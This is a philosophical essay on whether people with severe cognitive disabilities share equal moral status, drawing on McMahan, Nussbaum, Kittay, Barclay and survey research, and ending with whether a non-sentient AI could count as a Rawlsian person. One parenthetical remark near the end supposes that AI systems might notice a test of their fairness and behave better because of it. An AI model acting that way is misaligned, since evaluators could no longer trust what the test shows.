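Nussbaum instead uses a species norm to work out what people are entitled to. She lists central human capabilities, such as being healthy, having friends, playing and having some control over one's surroundings, and thinks a just society must secure each of them up to a threshold. She uses the same list for people with severe cognitive disabilities because a shorter one might tempt officials to stop trying. If Ruth's carers assumed that she could never have a friend, they would have little reason to introduce her to anyone.

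McMahan's objections to species norms as a measure of misfortune also apply here. If the norm is that of a typical adult, every baby falls far below it, yet we don't usually think of babies as badly off. If we set a separate norm for each age, failing sight and memory at ninety are not misfortunes, because they are normal at that age, and McMahan thinks nobody will accept that. Nussbaum can reply that she chose her capabilities by judging what matters in a human life, not by calculating an average, and that babies will normally acquire them in time.

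That is a sensible way to plan Ruth's care, and better than McMahan's standard, by which she is doing well if she is near the top of what is possible for her. But Nussbaum is describing what a society owes its citizens, and anyone who draws up a list of capabilities for Ruth must already think she is one of the people to whom society owes them.

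## Whether belief in human equality counts as evidence

Nussbaum isn't alone in starting from the belief that people like Ruth are our equals. Many defenders of human equality are surer of it than of any theory that tries to explain it. Every theory so far has left somebody out, let some animals in, or failed to explain why the property it relies on matters. That could mean that the belief is false. It could also mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet. (Sailors knew that the tides follow the moon long before Newton explained why.)

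### The Moorean argument

Vehmas and Curtis also have an argument for equality that doesn't depend on the human community relation they proposed or on any other theory. They model it on the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to sceptics who argued that nobody can know whether physical objects exist. Moore said he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that the sceptics' premises were true, so it was more reasonable to reject a premise than to doubt that he was holding a pencil.

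Applied to Ruth, whose capacities we have stipulated, the argument runs:

1. If moral status follows a being's own capacities, Ruth's status is no higher than that of some animals.
2. We are more certain that Ruth is our equal, and ranks above those animals, than that moral status follows capacities.
3. If we are more certain that a conclusion is false than that the premises leading to it are true, it is more reasonable to reject a premise than to accept the conclusion.
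4. So it is more reasonable to reject the claim that moral status follows capacities than to give up Ruth's equality.

People often reason this way. Someone who sees an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 can be sure it contains a mistake before she finds the step that divides by zero. If the argument works, McMahan's point at Stony Brook that nobody had given a cogent argument for equality is much weaker, because people can know things they can't explain.

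The Moorean argument is powerful only for someone who is *much* surer of the equality claim than of the capacity and overlap claims. At most two of these three claims, set out at the start, can be true, so a person's confidence in them, in percentages, shouldn't add up to more than 200. Suppose someone starts with 90 for capacity, 90 for overlap and 95 for equality. That makes 275, so she has to lose 75 points. If she leaves equality and overlap alone, her confidence in the capacity claim has to fall to 15. But a lead of five points is a poor reason to take all 75 points from one claim, and she might more sensibly lower all three.

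### Misplaced certainty

The obvious objection is that people have been certain of terrible moral beliefs. In Bérubé's example, a slave owner could have used Moore's reasoning to dismiss any argument for abolition. Moore and anyone else in the room could see and touch his pencil, but nobody can check Ruth's equality that way, and it is disputed whether a parent's closeness to her child can reveal the child's value.

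Vehmas and Curtis can reply that slave owners profited from their belief and held false views about the people they owned, whereas believing in Ruth's equality is mostly to the believer's disadvantage. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the belief's origin as well as its strength.

Vehmas and Curtis conclude that infants with anencephaly are worth less than most animals, yet many people are sure that killing such an infant would be seriously wrong. If a firm conviction should override theory in Ruth's case, they need to explain why it shouldn't in the infant's. Perhaps people are less certain about the infant, or would be if they understood that the infant can never be conscious.

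An opponent can use the same form of argument if they are more certain that a biological classification can't matter in itself than that Ruth ranks above a chimpanzee with greater capacities. By Moore's method, each side should then keep its own view.

### Singer's refusal and McMahan's test

Singer does not count such convictions as evidence. He has argued since the 1970s that our judgments about particular cases may be left over from discarded religions, or from customs that once helped groups survive. He concludes that contradicting these judgments does not count against a theory, and that we should start from principles that seem self-evident on reflection.

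Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal weight also relies on intuition, as Kagan's objection to it shows. Singer can reply that evolution is unlikely to have produced a taste for impartiality, so this intuition, at least, isn't a survival mechanism. But evolution isn't an obvious source of the belief that Ruth is our equal either, since many societies have abandoned disabled infants.

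McMahan is more willing to count such beliefs as evidence. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) quotes his view that we should treat common moral intuitions as "presumptively reliable" unless we can explain them by collective self-interest, discredited metaphysics, factual error or some other source that undermines them.

An intuition that passes this test must still cohere with our other convictions, and McMahan thinks the belief in human equality coheres poorly with them. He argues that we can't combine it with common views about late abortion, the use of chimpanzees' organs and animals that could never be conscious, unless we find a morally relevant difference that nobody has yet found. So the Moorean has to weigh equality against a group of convictions rather than one philosopher's premise.

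This is a stronger reply than Singer's because it accepts the Moorean's method. But it has less force against someone who already opposes late abortion and the use of animals in medicine, since that person gives up very little by continuing to believe in human equality. McMahan's own theory also has implications about injuring fetuses that he finds highly counterintuitive, so it doesn't fit our convictions perfectly either.

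### Whom people would save

Psychologists have tested how widely people share these convictions. For *Humans first* (2022), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed their checks.

In the first study, 250 participants imagined chimpanzees and humans with cognitive impairments who all had a deadly disease, with only enough medicine for one individual. The researchers specified the mental capacities of each and told participants that all could suffer equally. They excluded anyone who still rated the chimpanzees' capacities clearly below those of humans at the same level, but including these participants did not change the pattern. In the second study, 253 people faced similar choices involving imaginary chimpanzees with human-level or greater capacities.

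| Choice | Save the first | Either is equally right | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, both with lower capacities | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Human with lower capacities or chimpanzee with higher ones | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee (second study) | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human with higher capacities or human with lower ones | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
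| More capable human or less capable human (second study) | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% |

The first three rows support the belief that humans rank above animals whatever their capacities, though the 53.3% in the third row is not significantly more than half. The last two rows fit less well with belief in human equality, because a third of the participants in one study and half in the other would save the more capable human first, and almost nobody would save the less capable one first.

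So these Americans agreed more about putting humans before chimpanzees than about treating humans alike. The Moorean argument depends on both beliefs. Its defenders can fairly say that choosing whom to save isn't the same as ranking moral status, because a participant may have thought that the two humans were equals but that one would lose more by dying. But that reply also weakens the evidence in the first three rows, because choosing the human over the chimpanzee then doesn't show that participants gave her a higher moral status.

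Caviola and colleagues also tested the idea that people value humans because humans are normally rational. In a study of 559 people, about a third chose between humans and monkeys, and the rest chose between humans and members of an invented alien species. Some read that the aliens were typically as intelligent as humans, and others that the aliens typically had basic minds. The aliens' typical intelligence made no significant difference. This doesn't refute the species-norm account, which is about what matters, not what people think matters, but its defenders can hardly claim only to be spelling out what everybody already believes.

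When respondents chose between a human with basic capacities and an alien with advanced ones, their average answer was almost exactly at the point for flipping a coin, though opinions varied widely. Still, these answers give little support to the claim that common sense ranks every human as the equal of any rational being.

Some of the preference for humans looks like the partiality Williams defended. In another study, 79% of participants said that a human who could feed only one group should feed trapped humans rather than trapped chimpanzees, but 60% said that a chimpanzee in the same position should feed the chimpanzees. People who think each species may favor its own members needn't believe that humans have a higher moral status.

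### Killing and torture

Choices about killing come closer to testing for full moral status, with its right against being used. Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 103 people judged whether researchers could kill ten individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred others of the same species. One group read about chimpanzees, and the other about humans with severe cognitive impairments whose capacities were lower than the chimpanzees'. On a scale where higher numbers mean more permissible, the average was 6.72 for the chimpanzees and 3.64 for the humans. (There is probably a misprint here, or a different scale from the seven-point one in the main study. Answers that average 6.72 out of 7 can't vary as much as the reported figures imply.)

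In a separate study of 203 people, which again involved killing some to save more of the same kind, participants thought it worse to kill patients who had permanently lost all feeling than to kill puppies. People apparently believe that humans who have no experiences at all still deserve considerable protection, and this is the belief that anencephaly most challenges.

Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared killing with torture in three studies of a total of 472 people. In the first, 149 North Americans thought it worse to torture an animal and let it go than to kill it painlessly, but thought killing was worse when the victim was human. The second study, of 161 British students, named particular victims and only partly confirmed this. They thought torture was worse than killing for most of the humans too, most clearly for a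 baby, a child and "a person with a severe mental disability".

The scale only compares two harms to the same victim, so that last result isn't evidence that the students valued a disabled person's life less. A student could think that killing a disabled person is as bad as killing anyone else and that torturing her is even worse. Myers and colleagues suspect that the students felt particular sympathy for these victims when they imagined the torture.

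The third study asked 163 students about killing and torture separately. Once the researchers allowed for how much each victim could feel, students judged killing worse if the victim was human, but being human made little or no difference to how wrong they judged torture. Singer also gives equal pain equal weight and considers some killings worse than others. But he ranks killings by the victim's self-awareness, and the students' ratings of how well a victim could think and plan didn't predict their judgments. The study included only one human victim, described as a "person", so it can't show what the students would have said about Ruth.

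### Children

Young children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do. Kahane and Caviola report a study by Matti Wilks and colleagues of 224 adults and 249 children aged about six to ten. Given a choice between one human and a hundred dogs, 61% of the adults chose to save the human, while 71% of the children chose to save the dogs. More than a third of the children chose to save one dog over one human. The children rated the mental capacities of humans and animals much as the adults did, so they hadn't simply overestimated dogs' minds.

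In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the children cared less about species or less about intelligence. They told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others less smart, then asked which of two sinking boats to save. All the passengers could feel pain equally. When a smart person and an equally smart monkey were in danger, American adults favoured the person by 62 percentage points and American children by 14. In Spain, the margins were 60 and 18 points.

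For a less smart person and a really smart monkey, which is the comparison in the argument from marginal cases, adults in both countries favoured the person by only 16 points. And when both passengers were human, American adults favoured the smarter one by 50 points, while American children had no preference either way. On that question the children were the better egalitarians. (Spanish children favoured the smarter human almost as much as Spanish adults did.)

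Kahane and Caviola suggest that the full preference for humans probably develops during adolescence, but neither study included adolescents. The researchers questioned many of the children face to face or by video and most of the American adults through a written survey, which may have affected the answers. Children may also just find it harder to choose.

People acquire the preference for humans over animals late, but this doesn't discredit it, because children have to learn many moral truths. Diamond would expect children to still be learning what a human being is. Few adults would defer to the moral judgment of a seven-year-old who would save a dog rather than a drowning stranger. But if children learn the preference in order to feel better about eating pigs, there is more reason to doubt it.

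### When people hear the argument

Joffe, Bara and colleagues (2016), in *The ethics of animal research*, put the argument from marginal cases to about 1,200 members of the public in Canada and the United States. They first asked whether humans' more advanced mental abilities justify harmful research on animals, and 24% said yes. When they raised the overlap in these abilities between humans and animals, 60% said it made the justification much less convincing.

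Most of that majority had never accepted the justification. Among those who had, 48% found the reply convincing. Public support for harmful research barely changed, from 44% at the start to 41% at the end. Two of the four public samples came from a festival queue and a children's hospital, and the researchers presented replies to each argument for animal research but no counterarguments to those replies.

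The survey also asked what makes it wrong to experiment on vulnerable humans such as babies and people with severe brain damage. The most popular of the four answers, chosen by 49%, was that "they are still human". Only 29% had agreed that humans being a special kind is a good enough reason to experiment on animals. These answers are consistent, because someone can think that being human is enough to protect a person without thinking that it is acceptable to experiment on an animal because it isn't human. This view is close to Taylor's position.

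### A shared judgment or a shared bias

A defender of equality can cite these results. Most people still protect humans after hearing that the animals are cleverer, so their view can't merely be a factual mistake about capacities. If common moral convictions deserve any initial trust, the belief in human equality seems to deserve it too.

A critic can use the same results to argue that the conviction depends only on species membership. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Kahane and Caviola set out its strongest form, which holds that people's preference for humans reflects concern for mere species membership and comes from group self-interest, a liking for social hierarchy and discomfort about eating meat. According to this argument, such sources are unlikely to lead anyone to moral truths, so the preference is no evidence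 that humans matter more.

Kahane and Caviola cite some evidence for this. In a study of 257 people, those who favoured humans more also tended to have more racist attitudes (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist ones (0.41). Other work suggests that meat-eaters endorse speciesist beliefs more strongly after hearing ethical arguments for vegetarianism than after hearing health arguments. But Kahane and Caviola think the strong conclusion is premature, because many things shape these judgments and some may be morally relevant. They conclude only that the gap in status between humans and animals is considerably smaller than most people think.

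That caution is right, for two further reasons. First, the debunking argument assumes that species membership is morally irrelevant, which Scanlon and Diamond deny, so a critic who wants to persuade them has to rely on the belief's suspicious origins alone. Second, correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

The argument also challenges only one of the two beliefs in the equality claim. People who eat meat have an interest in believing that humans rank above pigs, but that interest gives them no reason to believe that Ruth is McMahan's equal. Typical adults would save money, and perhaps obtain some organs, if they ranked her lower. Narveson's bargainers have selfish reasons to protect disabled relatives, but those reasons don't require equality. People who like hierarchies would presumably be less attached to Ruth's equality, though Kahane and Caviola report no test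 of that.

So the belief that humans are one another's equals has less suspect origins than the belief that humans come first, but the rescue studies suggest that fewer people hold it firmly. Presenting the two as a single certainty makes the belief in equality seem more widely held than it is and hides the doubts about the origins of the belief that humans come first.

### What further evidence would help

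A study that followed children through adolescence could test whether eating meat explains the preference for humans. It would count against that explanation if the preference grew just as fast in families that had never eaten meat. If the preference grew mainly in children who had recently learned where meat comes from and kept eating it, that would support the explanation and weaken the case for defending the preference.

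It would also help to know how people's belief in equality changes as they get to know someone like Ruth. If carers and new acquaintances became surer that she was their equal as they came to understand her more accurately, that would favour the view that they are recognising something. It would count against that view if their certainty depended on how human she looked, or disappeared when they learned that an animal they loved had the same capacities.

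The most useful experiment would ask about equality directly. Participants could judge whether killing a person with a radical cognitive disability for her organs is as wrong as killing a typical adult for his, if the same number of lives were at stake and both had equally good futures ahead. If most people said yes, and still did after hearing McMahan's case against equality, the Moorean argument would at least be right about what we are certain of. If half ranked the typical adult higher, as half did in one of the rescue studies, the argument's second step would be false of many people.

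## Whether a graded view could be applied safely

Caviola and colleagues told participants in their rescue studies exactly what each human and chimpanzee could do. Doctors and judges have no such description of the people they make decisions about. To act on a graded view, they would have to find out whose capacities are low enough to give them a lower moral status, and what that status permits doctors and judges to do.

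### Whether anyone fits the description

In a passage that McMahan quotes, Kittay doubts that there are individuals "about whom one can say with any certainty" that they are human and have an animal's cognitive capacities. Häyry takes her to deny that such people exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to her the weaker claim that we have no reason to assume they do.

McMahan replies that brain development is gradual and can stop at any point. He adds that anyone who denies that a newly conscious fetus has lower capacities than a chimpanzee must name a capacity that the fetus has and the chimpanzee lacks, and explain why it matters morally.

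Appreciating music is a possible candidate, though for older people rather than fetuses. Kittay points out that some people with severe cognitive limitations, including her daughter Sesha, unmistakably appreciate it. McMahan concedes in a footnote that if no animal can do this, these people may not belong in his category, though he still asks whether appreciating music has anything to do with moral status. The concession is large because it may take Sesha out of the group whose status he questions, based on evidence her mother has had for decades.

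McMahan's argument also relies on what a fetus can do, which leaves out anything a person learns after birth. A woman whose brain stopped developing very early may have spent forty years among people who talk to her, feed her and play her songs. She may have learned a good deal from them or almost nothing, and we can't find out which by studying fetuses.

McMahan is probably right that such people exist. An infant with anencephaly has far lower capacities than a chimpanzee, and it would be surprising if no human fell in between. But to apply a rule, hospitals would have to identify particular people, and his argument doesn't show how.

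### Diagnoses and test scores

The simplest method would be to go by diagnosis, but the diagnostic line between severe and profound disability doesn't show whether someone thinks of herself as having a future. CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, severe*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, gives the wording of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases. ICD-11 separates the two levels only by everyday skills, which show how much help someone needs with washing and dressing. It doesn't separate them by intelligence because tests can't reliably tell people apart below the 0.003rd percentile, roughly the lowest three people in 100,000.

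Psychologists could try to test for the relevant capacity directly, but most of their tests weren't made for people with severe cognitive disabilities. *Cognitive and behavioral clinical outcome assessments in children* explains that test makers set their norms using very few children with moderate, severe or profound intellectual disabilities. This causes a "floor effect", where people with different abilities all score at or near the bottom. *Profile and development of adaptive behavior in adults with autism spectrum disorder* reports that no standardized test of cognition is suitable for French adults with the most severe disabilities. Psychologists find that these adults can't follow simple spoken instructions or name words. A score of zero could therefore mean that someone lacks the ability or that she didn't understand the task.

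Motor impairments may also prevent a person from answering. *Assessment of Cognition and Language Using Alternative Response Modalities* (Stadskleiv, Latham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one person in a thousand has motor impairments so severe that they struggle to point at a picture. Their cognition ranges from profound intellectual disability to typical or better, and nobody can judge it from how well they move.

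Stadskleiv and colleagues describe a woman in her mid-fifties who everyone thought had a profound intellectual disability. Nobody had offered her a communication aid. When researchers assessed her for a project on adults whose families struggled to understand them, they found that her disability was only moderate. For half a century, people had wrongly placed her in the group whose moral status philosophers debate, though hardly any philosopher would question the status of someone with a moderate disability.

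One case doesn't show how often this happens, and a reliable rate would be hard to get. In Norway and Sweden every child with cerebral palsy should be offered a cognitive assessment, but those with the most severe motor impairments often don't get one. Schools and clinics then have to guess at these children's cognitive abilities when they plan support.

A better method is for the tester to point to each picture in turn while the person signals yes or no, or to hold up a transparent sheet with a picture in each corner and watch where the person looks. Stadskleiv and colleagues asked 39 pairs to try both, with a student testing someone who played a child. The pairs made between zero and about 80 errors. Some testers gave cues by looking at the right picture or stressing the word "this" when they reached it. The researchers conclude that beginners can learn the procedure, which seems fair,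 but the study measured testers' mistakes, not how well the method works for disabled people.

Eye-tracking cameras can reduce the need for instructions. In *The use of eye-tracking technology as a tool to evaluate social cognition*, Jenner, Farran and colleagues (2023) note that the usual tests of social understanding depend on language and general reasoning, which makes them unsuitable for people with intellectual disabilities. In *Eye-tracking-based experimental paradigm to assess social-emotional abilities in young individuals*, Cavadini, Courbois and Gentaz (2022) adapted tasks from research on babies to see what nine young people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities preferred to look at. This method could reveal an unnoticed interest in other people. But a preference for looking at people isn't self-consciousness, and a person could have either without the other.

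Brain scans have shown that some patients who seem completely unresponsive after a brain injury can follow instructions, such as imagining a game of tennis. A tester can therefore conclude little from a person's lack of visible response. But these patients acquired their disabilities, so the research can't be used to estimate how many people with lifelong disabilities have hidden abilities.

Knowing someone for a long time doesn't remove all the doubt either. Wilson writes in *Review of Eva Feder Kittay, Learning from My Daughter* that Kittay doesn't presume to know what it is like to be her daughter, Sesha, and wishes more philosophers were as humble about people they have never met.

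### Facilitated communication

People also overestimate abilities, and the best-known case is facilitated communication. A helper, called a facilitator, supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak while that person types or points to letters. The method spread quickly in the United States in the early 1990s. People whom professionals had thought profoundly disabled seemed to be writing sentences and even poems, and many parents believed they were hearing from their children for the first time.

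Researchers tested facilitated communication by showing the disabled person one picture and the facilitator another, without telling either of them that the pictures differed. If the disabled person was the author, the typed word should have named the picture she saw. In these controlled tests, it typically named the facilitator's picture instead. Most facilitators were sincere and didn't realise that they were guiding the person's hand, much as people at a Ouija board don't realise that they are moving the pointer.

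These mistakes did serious harm. Some messages accused parents of abuse that had never happened. A disabled person could also lose whatever say she had, because everyone around her listened to the facilitator instead. The testers in Stadskleiv's study who glanced at the right answer made a milder version of the same mistake, so a good protocol has to control what the helper knows and does.

Facilitated communication is a reason to distrust hopeful reports about what someone can do, including some from loving families, but it doesn't make a graded view safer to apply. A hospital that wrongly placed some people above the line would still be wrongly placing others below it, and the first mistake wouldn't help the people harmed by the second.

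### Research

Under present rules, researchers may not enrol a person who can't consent in harmful research that won't benefit her. The American rule on animal tests described earlier, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes identify as the drug regulators' "Animal Rule", is useful for drugs against anthrax, for instance, because nobody may infect a person with anthrax to test a drug. Under a graded view, she might lose her protection from such experiments.

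Suppose regulators adopted a graded view and kept that rule. A monkey is a good research subject because its body resembles ours, but a human with a radical cognitive disability has a human body. If her status were no higher than the monkey's, she would be the better subject scientifically, and her moral status would not count against using her. The regulators could avoid this result by protecting monkeys too, which is largely what convergence recommends, but they would have to do so before lowering her status. Otherwise, she could be used in the same experiments until monkeys were protected.

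Starting in the 1950s, researchers at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York, deliberately gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. They had parents' consent and argued that the children would probably have caught the disease there anyway. They defended the experiments without appealing to graded moral status, but a graded view would have given them another argument.

### Ventilators

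Intensive care is a harder case because, in a shortage, some patients have to go without. Alabama said in a 2010 emergency plan for ventilator shortages that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilation. Disability organisations complained to the federal health department's civil rights office in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. In April the office announced it had resolved the complaint. Alabama, which said it had already replaced the plan, removed it from its websites and agreed not to bring back similar rules. No court ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

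The plan contained no statement that disabled people matter less, and someone could have defended it as a prediction about who would survive. But an intellectual disability is a poor guide to whether a ventilator will save a patient's life. To judge a patient's chance of survival, a hospital can check her lungs, heart and kidneys.

It would also have had to rely on whatever diagnosis was in her notes. If the woman in her mid-fifties had arrived at such a hospital before her assessment, the doctors would have read "profound" in her notes and had no time to find out that this was wrong.

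Rejecting graded moral status wouldn't guarantee a ventilator to a patient with a severe cognitive disability. Some health economists multiply each year of life by a score for its quality, so that twenty years at a quality of 0.5 count as ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this method counts disabled people's years for less, and that the method's defenders insist it is consistent with everyone's equal moral status. Whether or not they are right, a patient who loses a ventilator because of this calculation is no better off than one who loses it because of her moral status.

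According to McMahan, most people think it is permissible to let a person with a radical cognitive disability die only for reasons that would also justify letting a typical person die. They also think society should spend significant resources on keeping her alive, even if she has no living relatives. A graded view gives up the first belief, and a ventilator shortage is one of the few situations in which doctors would have to act on this difference between the two views.

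### Legal capacity

A person with legal capacity can hold rights and exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. Many countries let a court transfer these decisions to a guardian if someone fails a test of mental capacity. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must provide the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further, saying that states should replace guardians who decide for people with supporters who help them decide. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee said, the decision should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

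Supported decision-making removes the test that a person could fail and so lose her legal capacity. It suits a man who can understand a lease once his sister has explained it. It is less clear how it would work for someone who shows very few preferences. Her supporter may make the decision and call it an interpretation of her wishes. The supporter may even believe this, since facilitators in facilitated communication have sincerely mistaken their own words for those of the disabled person.

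Support can also turn into control over small things. Bérubé does not object to Nussbaum's idea that guardians should vote on behalf of people who can't, but at Stony Brook he asked her what guardians should do when someone wants to fill up on donuts and then sleep. The subtitle of an article on developmental disabilities had described this as a right. A supporter who respects someone's preferences must sometimes let her eat the donuts.

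A person can lack legal capacity without having lower moral status. A seven-year-old can't sign a lease, but nobody infers that killing her would be less wrong. So a country could keep guardians without accepting a graded view, and Article 12 doesn't refute that view. The danger is that a country that did accept it might use its courts' rulings on legal capacity to decide who has lower status. Those rulings depend on whether someone can manage her money or medical care, which many self-conscious people can't do.

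### Presuming full status

Given these difficulties, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests presuming that every human has full moral status. The presumption could be irrebuttable, meaning that no evidence about a particular person could overturn it. The law already uses rules like this. For example, a fifteen-year-old can't gain the right to vote by proving that she understands politics.

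The argument is that cognitive capacities are hard to assess, that people strongly tend to underestimate anyone with a cognitive disability, and that wrongly denying someone full moral status would be terrible. It may therefore be better to apply a rule regardless of our judgment in individual cases than to rely on that judgment. Bérubé's appeal to history, described earlier, supports the same rule. Wilson adds that the past decade or so has seen several cases of sterilisation of people who had cognitive disabilities or were merely presumed to have them.

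A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate a test of capacity would have to be. Suppose 10,000 people have a diagnosis of severe or profound disability, and 500 of them lack the capacity that full status requires. Suppose also that the test is equally accurate for people who have the capacity and people who don't.

| Accuracy of the test | Rightly placed below the line | Wrongly placed below the line | Share of those below who don't belong there |
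|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 500 | about 10 | 2% |

If a test for a capacity is right nine times out of ten, most of the people it places below the line don't belong there. Far more people have the capacity than lack it, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

Suppose that wrongly using someone who has full status is 100 times as bad as wrongly protecting someone who lacks it. Then nobody should act on a test result that says someone lacks full status unless it is more than about 99% likely to be right (odds of 100 to 1). Even the test in the last row reaches only 98%.

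The answer depends on the numbers. If half of the 10,000 lacked the capacity, a test with 99% accuracy would be wrong about only one in a hundred of the people it placed below the line. The factor of 100 is also open to dispute. If an experiment on one person could save thousands of lives, a utilitarian will say that wrongly protecting her also does great harm. Caution alone can't justify keeping the presumption in that case without a strong right against being used.

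Caution may also be warranted for animals, since we can't be certain that a chimpanzee or a pig lacks the relevant capacity either. McMahan himself appeals to moral caution when he argues that campaigners for disabled people should become vegetarians. A defender of the presumption can reply that most humans are self-conscious, so a human who seems not to be is more likely than a pig to have a capacity that we have missed. That is a good reason to be more cautious about humans, but it doesn't justify having no caution about pigs, and for chimpanzees the difference may be small.

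### If the tests were perfect

Imagine a scanner that could tell without error whether someone is self-conscious. The cost of error would then be zero, and the presumption would lose its basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to its own proposal, and adds that excluding people on the strength of such a test would count as moral progress. Suppose the scanner reported that Ruth isn't self-conscious. People who believe in her equality wouldn't congratulate the inventors on having corrected her status. So they can't have been relying only on the risk of a mistake. (Ian Carter's rule against inspecting people's abilities wouldn't stop anyone from using the scanner on her, because it begins only above the minimum.)

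It is hard to see how anyone could build such a scanner. Testing it would require people known to lack self-consciousness, and there is no agreement on what would show that someone lacks it. So the objection may never matter in practice. It still shows that the argument from error supports treating Ruth as our equal but doesn't support the claim that she is our equal.

The encyclopedia gives a second justification, which doesn't depend on the tests being inaccurate. When people meet a human being, they smile at her, talk to her and touch her in ways that they don't with animals, as though she could respond. This may help her develop abilities she would otherwise lack. Relatives and professionals report that the more time they spend with people who at first seemed unable to communicate, the more they can tell about those people's interests and moods. Even an accurate score taken before this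 contact could harm her if carers read it and stopped talking to her.

Because humans share bodies and genes, a human is more likely to respond to such treatment than an animal with similar abilities. The reason is therefore stronger for humans, though the encyclopedia doesn't rule out that the treatment could work with a dolphin. But a better scanner could measure what a person might still become, and then the same objection would apply again. Even without a scanner, we can be almost certain that an infant with anencephaly won't respond, and the encyclopedia accepts that its proposal leaves such infants out.

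### Social equality without an answer about moral status

In *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality*, Barclay (2023) argues that we can defend treating people with severe cognitive disabilities as our social equals without settling their moral status. She defines social status as a person's position among others, which depends on how others regularly treat them and how much power others have over their life.

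She imagines a residential home where staff walk into bedrooms without knocking and talk to adults as if they were toddlers. There are too few of them to make sure everyone gets a shower. Residents can't go out alone, and hardly anyone visits. Many are lonely and bored, and some are sometimes hungry. Anyone who thinks the residents have *some* moral status because they can suffer already has a reason to object. Singer can condemn the home without agreeing with Kittay that the residents are his moral equals.

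Proving that people with severe cognitive disabilities have equal moral status wouldn't be enough to correct how they are treated. Planners may have chosen an institution's site because land was cheap, and the staff may sincerely believe they are being kind. The proof also wouldn't tell us which inequalities are wrong. People stand when a judge enters the courtroom, and nobody thinks this insults their moral status. Barclay says we have to look at what a custom does to people to find out whether it is harmful.

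Barclay's approach can explain why it was wrong to wheel Sesha past the public area in a towel, which had puzzled Kittay because Sesha may not have felt slighted. Where staff are careless about privacy, residents are more exposed to abuse, whether or not they feel embarrassed. An owner can feed a dog from a bowl on the floor because this neither humiliates the dog nor encourages anyone to mistreat him. Barclay can therefore defend treating Ruth and Max differently without ranking them.

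But Barclay's argument protects interests, and other people's interests can outweigh them. She says utilitarians will accept her conclusions as long as the interests she defends aren't outweighed. In a badly run home, the competing interests are mostly in saving money and effort, so the residents have a strong case. In a drug trial or a ventilator shortage, other people's lives are at stake, and a person with a weaker interest in living could still lose her life. Barclay also says that her argument doesn't obviously apply to newborns. The argument covers most of what happens to people like Ruth day to day, but a right not to be killed or used would still require an argument about moral status.

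## When the higher-capacity being is an AI system

All the animals in the debate so far can feel pain, and philosophers mostly disagree about what else they can do. An AI system, by contrast, could draft a contract, run a project for weeks and argue about justice without feeling anything.

Theories that largely agreed about animals disagree about a machine like that. Singer and McMahan both think that a pig's pain matters, and that killing a self-aware being is usually worse than killing one that isn't. But Singer weighs interests, and on his view a machine that can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests to weigh. One way to reach McMahan's threshold is to act on reasons, and a machine might do that without any feelings. (He might want to add that it must be conscious, since he thinks each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness.)

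The disagreement affects how Ruth ranks against machines. She feels pleasure and pain but, we can stipulate, can't reason about what to do. If moral status depends on feeling, she ranks above every machine that feels nothing, but if it depends on reasoning, a machine could gain the same status as a typical adult while Ruth does not.

### Two powers without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a machine could be a person without being sentient. They start from the two capacities that make up moral personality in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he calls the two moral powers in his later book, *Political Liberalism*. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

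In the later book, unlike the earlier one, Rawls wants a conception of the person that citizens can share whatever they believe about souls or minds. He had also left open whether the capacities are necessary for equal justice, but he now calls them "necessary and sufficient" for full and equal membership of society in questions of political justice. A machine that had the capacities could therefore qualify for that membership, while Ruth may be excluded for lacking them.

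Most of the first power seems testable. Understanding the principles of justice means knowing what they are and roughly what justifies them. Applying them means judging, for example, whether a law violates some group's basic liberties. It is harder to say what it would mean for a machine to act *from* the principles instead of merely in line with them, because acting from them seems to depend on an inner motive.

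Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer by asking why Rawls cared about the difference. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them and defect once they have the upper hand. A stable society needs people who would keep to the terms in either position, and a machine could have that disposition without any feeling of commitment. Researchers could even test for it by putting the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another. (They would have to allow for systems that notice the test and behave better because of it.)

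One objection to crediting a machine with the second power is that nothing can be good *for* a machine that feels nothing, any more than showing a profit is good for a spreadsheet. The two philosophers reply that a conception of the good needn't be about feelings. Rawls would still say that an artist who cared only about her work, and not about her own happiness, had a conception of the good. He also says that wanting something more intensely doesn't strengthen a person's claim to it. On his view, citizens are entitled to a fair share of all-purpose means such as liberties, income and a free choice of occupation. A machine devoted to science could use these too, for instance by spending its income on computing power.

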